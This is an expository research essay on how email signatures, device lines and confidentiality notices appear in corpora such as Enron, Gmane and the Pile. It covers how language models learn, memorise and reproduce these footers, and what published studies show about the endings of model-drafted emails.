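Across the whole corpus, Chipmunk counted 400.3 million lines of MUA signatures and 158.9 million lines of personal signatures, against about 2 billion lines of ordinary paragraphs. On average, each message has 2.6 lines added by software and one line of personal signature. There are about 28 lines of appended text for every 100 lines of paragraphs, compared with 23 for every 100 lines of author text in the hand-labelled Enron sample. The two figures are surprisingly close, given that one corpus is an energy company's mail and the other is mostly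 technical lists, but the figure of 28 is affected by Chipmunk's labelling errors.

The balance between personal signatures and text added by software differs by language. In the German messages, Chipmunk found 5.3 million lines of personal signatures and 3.8 million lines of MUA signatures, which the mail program adds. In the English messages, text added by software outnumbered personal signatures by more than two to one. These totals reflect the particular mailing lists as much as the habits of people who speak each language.

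Jardim and colleagues labelled 625 of the Gmane emails by hand, in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Two annotators worked on every email and agreed on at least 92% of lines in each language. The table shows averages of their labels:

| Share of lines | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUA signatures | 12.04% | 3.84% | 9.04% |
| Personal signatures | 3.93% | 4.47% | 2.00% |
| Paragraphs | 16.33% | 17.36% | 27.61% |
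| Quotations | 52.43% | 59.02% | 46.20% |

The Portuguese emails contain almost as much appended text as ordinary writing. A typical one has about seven lines added by software, compared with three in French and two in Spanish. With only about 200 emails per language, a few mailing lists with long footers could account for the whole difference, so it doesn't show that Portuguese speakers are more inclined to use device lines.

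The percentages in the table are best read as descriptions of those 625 emails only, because the French sample may not be typical of the French messages as a whole. The hand-labelled sample has 33 lines of MUA signature for every 100 lines of paragraphs, while Chipmunk counted only 12 per 100 across all the French messages. Chipmunk missed some lines, but probably not two thirds of them, since a newer system trained on the same English data found 91% of the MUA lines in the French sample. The difference more likely comes from which emails were chosen for the sample.

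Measured frequencies also depend on where a labelling scheme draws its boundaries. Bevendorff and colleagues labelled 8% of the lines in their Enron emails as quotations, while Lampert and colleagues classified nearly 59% of their non-blank Enron lines as replies or forwards. Different samples and the treatment of blank lines account for some of the difference. Enron's mail software also marked quoted and forwarded mail in an unusual way, so text that one scheme treats as part of a forward may be an ordinary paragraph in the other. A signature inside such a message would then count as appended text in one corpus and as quoted mail in the other.

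Bevendorff and colleagues provide the processed corpus only to researchers and academic institutions and forbid passing it on for other purposes, so a company could not simply train a commercial model on the labelled version. The unlabelled messages were openly available from Gmane and other archives in 2020.

### Two ways to prepare the same emails

Developers rarely use any of these labels when they assemble training data. They decide what to remove, and their decisions can differ widely, as they did in two preparations of the Enron emails.

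Styler (2011), in *The EnronSent Corpus*, prepared the Enron emails for linguists studying how people write. He took 96,107 messages from the users' sent folders, because these had the highest proportion of human-written text. A script then removed headers, quoted and forwarded messages, HTML emails, advertisements for mail services, and Enron's standard signatures and letterheads. According to the corpus's accompanying file, *The Enron Sent Corpus v1.0*, the script deleted over 2.5 million lines and left 2.2 million.

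Styler made the script aggressive because he would rather lose some human writing than keep too much other text. He warned that it still left forwarded articles, automated messages and stray headers. It also left phone numbers, so some personal signatures presumably survived.

His choice of folders may also have excluded text before the script ran, because text that a server adds is usually missing from the sender's own copy, as with Anna's notice. If sender and recipient both worked at Enron, the full corpus could contain the same email with and without a notice, and EnronSent would have kept only the version without it.

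The second preparation is part of the Pile, a collection of English text for training language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It combines 22 datasets, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) included the Enron emails because their other sources contained little email. They describe the processing in one sentence. They used a program called mailparser to extract the body of each message, and made each body a separate document. The script's repository, EleutherAI's *pile-enron-emails* (2020), is under 7 kilobytes, which leaves little room for rules that recognise signatures or notices.

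This procedure removes the email's header, where a mail program may identify itself, but keeps the body, so a BlackBerry line or confidentiality notice there would stay. The datasheet by Biderman and colleagues says that the Pile's documents were processed "to remove autogenerated text" and that some got through, but it is describing all 22 datasets together. Neither the paper nor the datasheet mentions such a step for the Enron emails in particular, and the paper marks them as a dataset used with "minimal preprocessing".

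The Pile also kept duplicate emails. Gao and colleagues removed repeated documents only from their two large collections of web pages, because they lacked the computer memory to do the same for the rest. The Pile has 517,401 Enron documents, more than two and a half times as many as Klimt and Yang kept after discarding the folders full of copies. One complete pass over the Pile includes the Enron emails twice, so an email that the mail software had stored in two folders would appear four times, along with its footer.

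The Enron emails are nevertheless a tiny part of the Pile. They take up 0.88 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a billion bytes), which is 0.14% of the training text even with the second pass. If about 7% of that is appended text, as in the hand-labelled sample, it makes up roughly one part in ten thousand of the Pile. The estimate is rough because the sample excluded duplicates and was measured in lines rather than bytes. The appended text would still come to something on the order of a hundred megabytes of signatures, notices and taglines. Developers trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and several other models on the Pile.

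The Pile's web pages may contain more appended text than its emails, since web pages make up 18% of the collection and include public mailing-list archives. Gao and colleagues counted every sequence of 13 words or symbols in their data from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Rows of hyphens were the most common, with 11 million occurrences. Menu text from discussion forums occurred about 180,000 times, and advertisements and standard wording from news agencies were also among the 1,000 most common sequences. The examples they list include no confidentiality notice, though one would be long enough to appear. The count could not show how often "Sent from my iPhone" occurs, because it has only four words.

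## How does a language model learn to write a signature or a notice?

A base model learns footers in the same way as it learns the rest of an email, by learning to predict each next token. For a document consisting of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, the training procedure tries to reduce the *loss*:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term in the training loss measures how improbable the model rated one token, given all the tokens before it. The term is zero for a token given a probability of 1 and large for a token given a low probability. *Active Data Pattern Extraction Attacks on Generative Language Models*, by Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues, applies the same rule to programs that suggest email replies. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the incoming message and the reply so far.

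The formula counts every token equally, regardless of who produced it. In Anna's email, "Monday", which she typed, counts as much as "addressee", which is in the notice her employer's server attached. The model reduces its loss by learning to predict either, but the notice is much easier to predict.

### Cheap to continue, uncertain to begin

Suppose that many firms use the same 40-token notice. A model trained on many copies of it might, to use invented numbers, give the first token a probability of 20% and each later token 99%. The loss on a token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. The first token then has a loss of 2.3 bits and the other 39 together have a loss of 0.6, so about four fifths of the total comes from the first token.

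Measurements on real text also suggest that models predict repeated text more easily. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) report perplexity in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. *Perplexity* is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain about each token as it was on average. One model had a perplexity of 10.1 on news sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on sentences without them. For another model, the difference was smaller, with perplexities of 7.7 and 9.5. Encoding forty tokens at a perplexity of 10 takes about 133 bits, compared with less than 3 for the invented notice.

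A model is also more likely to reproduce a passage exactly when it has already been given more of it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), did so for 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately included a lot of repeated text, so these percentages are higher than they would be for the training data as a whole.

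A personal signature is harder to predict. The model can learn the layout, with a job title and then a phone number below the name, but it cannot predict the digits from the message. Eight random digits take about 27 bits to encode, roughly nine times as many as the whole invented notice. The model can learn to write a plausible signature for anyone, but it can reproduce Anna's real number only if it has stored it. Some tokens in standard text are also harder to predict, such as the company's name in a notice or the device after "Sent from my".

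The main uncertainty comes after "Regards, Anna". The next thing could be a phone number, a device line, a notice, a quoted message or the end of the document. If a notice follows a fraction $f$ of such emails and the model gives it probability $p$, the average cost of this step is

$$-f \log p - (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = f$, so training pushes the model towards the real rate. The rate depends on the preceding text, so the model may give a notice a higher probability in a message about a client's lease than in one about a birthday.

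### How picking a token can change the habit

A model does not necessarily reproduce the rates it has learned, because the program still has to pick a token from the probabilities. This step is called *decoding*, and one common setting for it is the *temperature*. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) explain in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities and that higher values make the text more random. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and *greedy decoding* always picks the most likely one.

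As an illustration, suppose that a notice follows 20% of emails overall and 70% of emails from law firms, and that the model has learned both rates exactly. If the start of the notice is a choice between two options, a temperature of $T$ changes its probability from $p$ to

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

The results for a draft that gives no clue to the sender's profession and for one that clearly comes from a law firm are:

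| Decoding | Drafts with a notice, no clue | Drafts with a notice, law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 33% | 60% |
| Temperature 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 6% | 84% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Decoding can remove a pattern found in the training corpus or exaggerate it. Depending on the decoding method, the same model could add a confidentiality notice to none of the emails it drafts for lawyers or to all of them. The share of drafts with a notice therefore doesn't directly measure what the model learned.

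The two-way choice is a simplification that especially affects greedy decoding. Suppose the 70% of law-firm emails with a notice open it in three ways, with 25% starting with "This", 25% with "Confidentiality" and 20% with "The". The other 30% simply end. Ending is now the most likely option, so greedy decoding never adds a notice, although most of the emails had one. At a temperature of 0.5, about 65% of drafts would get a notice, instead of 84% with the two-way choice. A line with one standard wording, such as "Sent from my iPhone", does not split its probability among different openings.

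### Why removing duplicates may leave the notice

Developers usually remove repeated text from training data, which is called *deduplication*. Whether this removes a notice depends on what they compare.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods. The first compares whole documents and removes one if it shares enough short runs of words with another and the two texts are more than 80% alike. If Harrow & Pike's notice appears under one email about a floor plan and another about an unpaid invoice, both emails stay, each with its notice, because the messages differ. But if the messages are short and the notice is very long, this method could discard one of the emails entirely. For example, two unrelated 20-token messages above the same 150-token notice would be about 88% alike.

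The second method finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that appears in more than one document and removes the repeats. It leaves Anna's messages unchanged but deletes a long notice from all but one of the documents that contain it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, a 2024 review, notes that developers who match passages must also decide how much of the surrounding text to delete. Lee's method deletes only the repeated passage, so the rest of the message stays.

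To measure the effect of removing duplicates, Lee's team trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, and had each generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. With the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.189%, and removing repeated passages reduced it to 0.138%. These results may not carry over to email footers, because whole web pages often repeat, while footers are repeated text attached to messages that are mostly unique.

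The passage method doesn't remove repeated text shorter than 50 tokens. Anna's employer's notice has 28 words and is probably below that threshold, so the method could leave it under her colleagues' emails. It would certainly leave "Sent from my iPhone" if that were the only repeated text. But all of Anna's emails end with the same text, from "Regards, Anna" to "delete it", which is probably long enough to be removed. The method is therefore more likely to remove a frequent sender's complete footer than a short line that appears in emails from millions of phones.

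Comparing paragraphs instead can catch shorter text, but only if it forms its own paragraph and the wording is identical. Repeated paragraphs had already been removed from C4, yet Lee's team still found one 61-word passage in it 61,036 times, presumably inside paragraphs that differed elsewhere.

Corpus makers differed in which of these methods they used. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that the makers of RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400 removed repeated passages, and those of Dolma removed repeated documents and paragraphs. The makers of SlimPajama and the developers of GPT-3 looked for near-duplicate documents. The Enron emails in the Pile were not deduplicated. The same notice could therefore almost disappear from one corpus and remain thousands of times in another.

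### What repetition does to memory

A model will probably memorise the wording of a notice that appears often in its training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and memorisation the most widely corroborated result in this field. Carlini and colleagues had earlier measured it in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, using passages that occurred there between 2 and 900 times. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but reproduced those with many copies much more often. Each tenfold increase in model size also added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model could complete.

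A model can complete a passage without having memorised it. Carlini's team gave the same test to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. A model could likewise finish "If you have received this message in" without having stored any particular firm's notice.

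The closest parallel to a confidentiality notice may be a software licence, which is also legal text that people attach unchanged to other material. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, mentions that GPT-2 could reproduce the entire MIT licence, which may have appeared thousands of times in its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes merged the MIT licence with another licence, the GPL. A model could similarly combine wording from several companies' notices.

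In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied repetition by training models on the same web text with and without extra passages, which they inserted at random up to 256 times. This let them separate the effect of repetition from any differences in how easy the passages were to remember. The models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them.

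A model might therefore become less likely to reproduce one company's unusual notice, from a single leaked mailbox, as the rest of the corpus grows. It is less likely to stop reproducing a standard notice or device line, because a larger collection of emails also contains more copies of it, spread throughout training. This is an inference from the results of Wei's team, who did not test email footers.

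Companies often change a few words in a notice, and exact matching can miss the altered copies. Shilov and colleagues measured how much these near-copies contribute to memorisation. They replaced 10% of the tokens in artificial 100-token passages and found that each altered copy counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, a copy still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. A thousand lightly edited notices from different firms might contribute about as much to memorisation as six hundred identical ones.

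The 2026 study also found that much repetition can survive deduplication. In SlimPajama, whose makers had removed near-duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed from it by about 10%.

It is less clear whether two notices with the same meaning but different wording reinforce each other. Shilov's team found that shared tokens mattered much more than shared meaning. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. Near-identical text in the training data predicted whether the model copied the wording of Python code, but code with the same meaning was not a statistically significant predictor. However, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act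 increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

These findings may be compatible. Training on a German notice could strengthen a model's tendency to end business emails with a warning, without making any English sentence easier to recall. If so, removing repeated wording from a capable model's training data might reduce verbatim copying but leave much of that tendency.

Developers can also change the loss. For *Apertus* (2025), a family of open language models, they used a "Goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the calculation so that the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. The models recalled book passages that had appeared up to 128 times in training no better than unrelated passages. This is strong evidence that memorisation is partly a design choice. However, a popular device line may appear far more than 128 times, and a model that cannot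 recite a long notice may still write a new one.

When a model drafts a reply to a thread that already contains a notice, it can copy the notice from the thread instead of recalling it from training. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for signs of recall and copying in a model's internal activity. When an exact copy of a memorised text appeared earlier in the input, the signs of copying grew stronger and those of recall grew weaker. A model's reproduction of a notice that is already in the thread is therefore poor evidence that it had memorised the notice.

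### Stored names, addresses and phone numbers

Personal signatures are repeated less often than notices, but a model can memorise their details too. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports that small models trained on the mail of individual Enron users memorised three secrets that were already in the emails. The researchers had first removed automatically generated emails and quoted messages, but this would not have removed a signature from an ordinary email.

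Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus. They left out Enron's own addresses because a model could guess them from their regular pattern. Given the 200 tokens before each address, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 8.80% of the addresses correctly. It completed 5.47% when given 50 tokens, and a much smaller model completed only 1.11% when given 200.

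Given only a person's name, without the company's domain, the larger model got at most 1.24% of email addresses right. It got 0.19% right in a comparison set of addresses that were not in the training data, so memory probably explains most of the difference. But the model was bad at connecting a stored address with its owner.

Given the domain and five examples, the model predicted 37% of the addresses correctly, while a simple rule based on common address formats predicted 47%. A believable email address in a draft may therefore come from a learned format and doesn't show that the model memorized it. The study isn't direct evidence about signatures, because many of the addresses appear in the headers that mail programs insert above quoted messages.

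Nasr and colleagues found more direct evidence in ChatGPT. From the version that used GPT-3.5, they recovered a real person's email signature, including contact details. It was one of more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data that they extracted. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. This rate comes from an experiment designed to expose training data, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT put a stranger's phone number in an ordinary email. But the experiment shows that the model had stored such details and that post-training had not removed them.

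A model does not have to memorise a signature as a whole. Wei's team inserted artificial biographies containing email addresses, jobs and random identifiers into training data, and found that the models memorised some kinds of detail better than others. A draft could therefore contain a real name and job title with an invented phone number.

### What post-training may change

Post-training probably changes how often a model writes text it has stored. Nasr's team gave the chat version of GPT-3.5 short random snippets and asked it to repeat and continue them. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long passages that the team could match to web data. The share was at least 0.85% for a related version designed to continue text instead of chatting. The chat format also makes it harder to get a model to continue an arbitrary document, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

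These figures cover copied passages of 50 tokens or more, so they exclude short additions such as device lines. The effect of post-training on these additions has to be inferred from how post-training works.

Training on example answers probably makes a model less likely to write automatically added text. If a developer pays someone to write a sample email to a landlord, that person types it into a form, and no phone or company server adds anything. The model then learns from the answer with much the same loss as in pretraining, so hundreds of examples that stop after the sign-off probably make a device line such as "Sent from my iPhone" less likely there. Examples taken from real correspondence, or written by another model, could have the opposite effect. Examples about landlords and job applications may also do little to stop the model from ending a lawyer's letter with a notice.

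A rater who sees "Sent from my iPhone" under a draft may think it is a mistake and give the draft a lower score, but may also think a confidentiality notice makes a solicitor's email look professional. Training on such ratings would favour notices in legal drafts and remove device lines, even though software usually adds both.

Post-training may also explain placeholders such as "[Your Name]". Someone writing an example for an unknown user has no name to sign with, and can use a bracketed label instead of inventing one. But a base model can also learn placeholders from email templates on web pages. Data cleaning is a third possible source. In the pipeline for suggested replies that Jayaraman and colleagues describe, developers can filter out names and phone numbers before training. If they replace each number with a label instead of deleting it, the model will learn to write the label.

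None of this would teach a model that a phone normally inserts a line such as "Sent from my iPhone". If someone gives a draft a lower rating because it includes that line, the rating indicates only that the draft was worse with it.

### Would source labels teach the model who added the text?

Developers could put information about the source into the training text, most simply as a label at the start of each document, such as "email from a law firm". If the label is $s$, the model learns $p(x_t \mid s, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ instead of the probability without $s$. In the invented example, this would help the model tell the 70% cases from the 20% cases. However, the label covers the whole email, so it would not distinguish Anna's sentences from the notice.

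A label on each line of the training text could mark whether software added it. The "MUA signature" label in the Gmane corpus, which marks text added by a mail program or mailing list, is close to what would be needed. If the label came immediately before the line, the model would have to predict the label first, so its uncertainty about whether a footer comes next would fall on the label instead of the footer's first word. The model would learn which wordings and positions go with the label, and a developer could then ask for an email without any such lines.

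That would be useful, but the model might have learned only a list of familiar footers. Chipmunk, the program trained on the Gmane labels, missed many more of these lines in Enron's emails than in mailing-list messages. A language model is trained on far more text and might generalise better. It would have learned provenance only if it connected the label with how text gets into a message, even for text it had never seen.

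A model can memorise labelled text without learning much about its source. Huang's team found that a model could store an email address without reliably connecting it to its owner. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted chats labelled with usernames into the training data, then asked the models to match a username to one of ten descriptions of people. The models did little better than chance, although they had memorised the chats. When asked to match a description to a username, they scored 34% at best, for chats that had appeared 64 times. Both tasks required the models to infer what a person was like, which is harder than recognising a footer.

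Data cleaning could also remove the labels. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often repeat across documents, so deduplication can delete them and keep the content. Deduplication would probably remove a standard line such as "added by the mail server", especially if it came with a long notice. Developers would have to add the labels after deduplication or protect them from it.

The labels would also have to be right, and annotators cannot always tell the source from the finished email. The most reliable time to record the source is when the phone or server inserts the text.

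## What do models put at the end of the emails and letters they draft?

Published examples show language models ending emails with a sign-off and a placeholder such as "[Your Name]". Apparently no one has published a count of how often models add a device line, a confidentiality notice or an unsubscribe footer. Researchers have had models write many thousands of emails, but usually to study phishing, privacy or tone, so they had little reason to look at the last lines. The evidence is mostly single examples printed in papers, along with one measurement of how long the endings are and a forum user's story about an embarrassing email.

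### Generators trained on Enron

Before ChatGPT, researchers built small email generators from the Enron corpus. In *Two-Stage Stochastic Natural Language Generation for Email Synthesis*, Chen and Rudnicky (2014) described a program that chose the order of an email's parts and then wrote each part. They hand-labelled every sentence in their training emails, using ten labels including "greeting", "request", "regard" (a closing expression of respect or concern) and "signature".

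Chen and Rudnicky adopted Lampert's division of emails into the sender's text, quoted text and boilerplate, and modelled only the sender's text. Their program therefore had no confidentiality notices or advertisements to learn from. They used "signature" to mean only the sender's name in the sign-off, such as the "Louise" that closes an email from Louise Kitchen, not a block of contact details.

Chen and Rudnicky had replaced names, places and dates in the training text with slots such as "[Person]", which the program filled in at the end. It rejected any draft containing a slot it had no value for, so a reader would never have seen "Hi [Person]".

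Das and Verma (2020), in *Modeling Coherency in Generated Emails by Leveraging Deep Neural Learners*, trained small neural networks on a much larger part of the corpus, about 517,000 emails. They replaced names of people and places with the tag "ent", email addresses with "emailID" and web links with "link", and removed HTML fragments, broken links and special characters. They do not list removing signatures or notices as a cleaning step, so these presumably stayed in the training text with some details replaced by tags.

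One of the four sample emails that Das and Verma print ends with "Best wishes. ent". The network had learned that a name follows "Best wishes", but the cleaning had replaced names with the tag "ent". Another sample contains a "P.S." about reports. None of the four has a notice, but the generated emails in their reader test averaged only 12 words, less than half the length of Anna's notice.

In *Language Synthesis*, an undated project, students trained similar networks on their own mail. Asked about using a computer, one network replied with some travel dates and "Love Peter". Another broke lines mid-sentence and began the new lines with ">", much as mail programs mark quoted text. The mark may be left over from mail programs, but it also appears in the students' text-message samples, so their own formatting could have added it.

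### Placeholders and a missing attachment

In *Targeted Phishing Campaigns using Large Scale Language Models*, Karanjai (2022) asked ChatGPT and GPT-3 for an email from a university president asking students to complete a course survey. ChatGPT's email ended with "Best regards" and "[Name], President [University]". GPT-3's ended with "Sincerely" and "[Your Name]", and had "[insert form URL here]" in place of the link.

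Both models used bracketed placeholders for facts missing from the request. ChatGPT also included the sender's job, the one relevant fact it had been given, and so produced the outline of a personal signature. Unlike Chen and Rudnicky's program, neither model held back a draft with empty slots, so the user had to notice the gaps.

Karanjai also tested GPT-2 and OPT, an open model from Meta, after further training on email. These models had to continue the president's email from its opening. OPT's continuation closed with "Best Regards", "UofH Office of Admissions", a tag in place of an email address, and the words "See attached file" followed by the name of a PDF. The file did not exist, and the prompt had not mentioned UofH or an admissions office.

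Of these examples, the attachment line looks most like text added by software. It resembles the automatic references to attachments that Lampert and colleagues labelled separately in the Enron emails, which Karanjai lists among the training data. A person could also have typed such a line, so the resemblance doesn't prove where OPT learned it. "UofH" is presumably the University of Houston, where Karanjai worked. Enron was also based in Houston, so the name could have come from its employees' emails.

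The OPT example can't show whether the model would have invented a phone number or an email address, because Karanjai had used a cleaning program to remove both from the training data. The output has tags where they would appear.

These examples are not a fair basis for concluding that assistants write placeholders while models closer to a base model write leftover text from email software. ChatGPT and GPT-3 received a request, whereas GPT-2 and OPT received an opening to continue and had extra training on email. One of the GPT-2 examples also breaks off mid-sentence, before any ending. Karanjai generated 100 samples with each model but did not count how they ended.

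*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to write invented emails that could pass for Enron's. The researchers told Gemma to use realistic names instead of placeholders and to give only the body of the email. They also told it that there were no smartphones, which would have discouraged lines such as "Sent from my iPhone". The instruction about placeholders suggests that the researchers had seen them or still expected them, but it doesn't show how often Gemma writes them.

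Gemma put subject lines at the top of the printed examples even though the prompt asked for the body alone. One subject line begins "Re: Calpine Q4 '98 numbers". Mail programs add "Re:" when someone answers a message, and the prompt gave Gemma no message to answer. But people wrote "Re:" at the top of business letters long before email, so Gemma may have been following that convention.

### Are the endings longer?

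The one relevant measurement comes from Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Creative Choke Points for AI Generated Texts*. They compared 1,632 Enron emails with 6,289 emails written by the models GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model received the header of a real email, details of its sender and recipient, and a short summary. Another model then divided every text into an introduction, a body and a conclusion.

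On average, the conclusion took up 13% of a human email and 20% of a model's email. The table compares this with news articles and student essays, which the team treated the same way. The word counts are approximate because each is an average length multiplied by an average share.

| | Conclusion in human texts | Conclusion in models' texts | Increase in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 13% (23 words) | 20% (29 words) | 28% |
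| News articles | 20% (62 words) | 28% (81 words) | 30% |
| Essays | 22% (59 words) | 26% (73 words) | 23% |

The figures do not separate sign-offs from closing sentences such as "Please let me know if you have any questions." Six extra words would be enough for "Best regards" with a name and a job title. But the models' conclusions to news articles and essays, which don't have signatures, were longer by about the same amount, so the extra words in the emails could all be in closing sentences.

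The human emails were also an unusual selection, because Tripto's team kept only messages from one Enron employee to another and excluded automated, forwarded and bulk mail and anything with an attachment. That would have removed most of the provider taglines and unsubscribe footers in the corpus. The comparison therefore can't show whether models write more or less appended text than ordinary mail contains.

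### Who decided how the emails would end?

In several other collections, the researchers' instructions or editing partly determined how the emails ended. *LeakSealer* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to write 100 work emails from invented people at invented companies. The prompt included the instruction "Remember to close your email with the sign-off", and people then corrected the results. A sign-off in one of these emails therefore doesn't show that Llama would have written one without being told.

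*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes a tool for answering email on a phone, in which a model writes replies to individual sentences. The model is then prompted to fix mistakes and add a greeting or sign-off "if missing". The prompt does not include a request for a device line, such as "Sent from my phone", although the user would be on a phone.

Human editing causes the same difficulty in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026). ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the emails in pairs, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same subject. People reviewed each pair and rewrote emails that seemed too simple, too repetitive or too similar to the other email in the pair. An unusual footer could therefore have come from ChatGPT or from an editor, and editors could have deleted others.

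Models may also invent details because their instructions ask for them. For *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), researchers had models supply missing links and attachment names. For example, an email meant to make its reader open an attachment had to name a file. Legitimate emails could use real web domains, but phishing emails could use only invented or look-alike ones, so a false address in this collection may be what the researchers requested.

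Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) interfered less in *EnronSR*, giving GPT-3 real Enron emails with the prompt "write a response for this email message" and collecting 3,683 replies. GPT-3's first sentences averaged 9.5 words, close to the 9.8 in human replies. Shay's team also compared emotional tone and meaning, but not endings. Counting the endings might require generating the replies again, because the published dataset's tables have no column for them.

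EnronSR also includes suggestions from Smart Reply, the feature that offers Gmail users three short answers to an email. Google's staff had checked the possible answers in advance. The suggestions, such as "Sounds good", averaged about three words and had no sign-off or signature.

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested email assistants on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them legitimate. Of the legitimate emails, 99.5% had a personalised greeting. Litvak's description of these emails does not include a similar figure for sign-offs or footers, although some are newsletters, which would normally carry an unsubscribe footer. The greeting figure would be a poor guide to what a model does unprompted, because the emails followed strict rules meant to keep them from looking like phishing.

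Tone may also affect how emails end. According to *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), models mostly wrote formal, empathetic emails, while people's emails varied more. When models rewrote people's emails, the emails became more formal and empathetic. A more formal draft might have a fuller sign-off, or even a notice, but the study measured tone, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

### Device lines, notices and unsubscribe footers

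None of these studies reports a rate for device lines, confidentiality notices or unsubscribe footers, and none of their printed examples clearly contains one. Their absence from the examples is weak evidence that models avoid them, because a model that added a notice to half its emails would still produce an example without one half the time.

Even checking all 100 of Karanjai's samples from one model would leave much uncertainty about how often it adds a device line. If a model adds one with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent drafts is $(1-p)^{100}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so finding none would not rule out a rate of one draft in 33. Finding none in a set as large as the 6,289 emails in Tripto's study would make any rate above about one in 2,100 unlikely, at least for those models and prompts.

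The privacy study that used Gemma produced the largest set of emails that someone could check. The team mixed its invented emails into the Enron corpus, trained Gemma further on the result, and had each trained model write 100,000 emails. The models wrote at a temperature of 1, so notices should appear at roughly the rate each model had learned. The team measured how much private text leaked and how closely the emails resembled real ones overall, but didn't count footers.

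A count of those emails would have limits. The team cut training emails off at 1,024 tokens, so Gemma would not have seen the footers of the longest ones. The count would also describe a model trained to imitate Enron's employees around 2001, and an assistant helping someone write to a landlord today could behave quite differently. Comparing these emails with the ones Gemma wrote earlier as an assistant would be informative, but the two sets used different prompts.

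Users' reports are even weaker evidence. In *caught using chatgpt to write email*, a thread on the parenting forum Mumsnet, Jidemummu199 (2025) worried about having sent an email with ChatGPT's header and footer left in. Another user called the leftover text a disclaimer. It may have been a confidentiality notice, but it could equally have been ChatGPT's remarks to the user about the draft, such as an offer to change the tone, which are not part of the email itself.

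There is also too little evidence to compare different kinds of mail. Nearly all of these collections imitate business email, and "Love Peter" is the only clearly personal ending. Among the messages whose endings are printed, Karanjai's survey request is the closest to a bulk mailing, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-3 gave it an unsubscribe footer. A real university might well leave one out too, since the message is not marketing.

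No one appears to have compared how models end emails with how they end printed letters. The comparison would be useful because a sign-off and a job title belong in both, while "Sent from my iPhone" makes no sense on paper.

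## Can a model tell that software wrote the line, and how could one test it?

Suppose a model reads Anna's email. It could *label* the last paragraph as a confidentiality notice. It could *explain* that Harrow & Pike's mail server probably attached the notice after Anna pressed "send". When she next asks for a draft, it could *act* on that knowledge by stopping at "Regards, Anna" and leaving her phone and her employer to add the rest.

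A model may be able to do one of these without the others. Bianca Bosker knew that phones add "Sent from my iPhone" and typed it on her laptop anyway. A model that finds every footer in a mailbox could still add a line like that to a printed letter. Most of the published evidence is about labelling, which is the least useful of these for predicting how a model will write.

### Finding the footer

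A program can label a signature without any information about where signatures come from. *langmail 0.9.0*, a software package that prepares emails for language models, uses fixed rules. It looks for the old "-- " separator and allows up to 10 lines for a signature below it. After a sign-off it allows up to 60, because corporate signatures can include promotional links and legal disclaimers. Jardim and colleagues report that researchers have identified signatures by their wording and layout since 1999.

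Yumashev's *Stripping signatures from emails* describes how Jitbit, which makes help-desk software, trained an open model to remove signatures, logos and confidentiality notices from customers' emails. He writes that large models "actually understand" that this text is junk. But it is junk to a support agent because it doesn't describe the customer's problem, and the same is true of a job title the customer typed by hand. A model could therefore recognize junk without knowing whether software added it. Yumashev also warns that the model may occasionally remove something meaningful, so agents can still open the original email.

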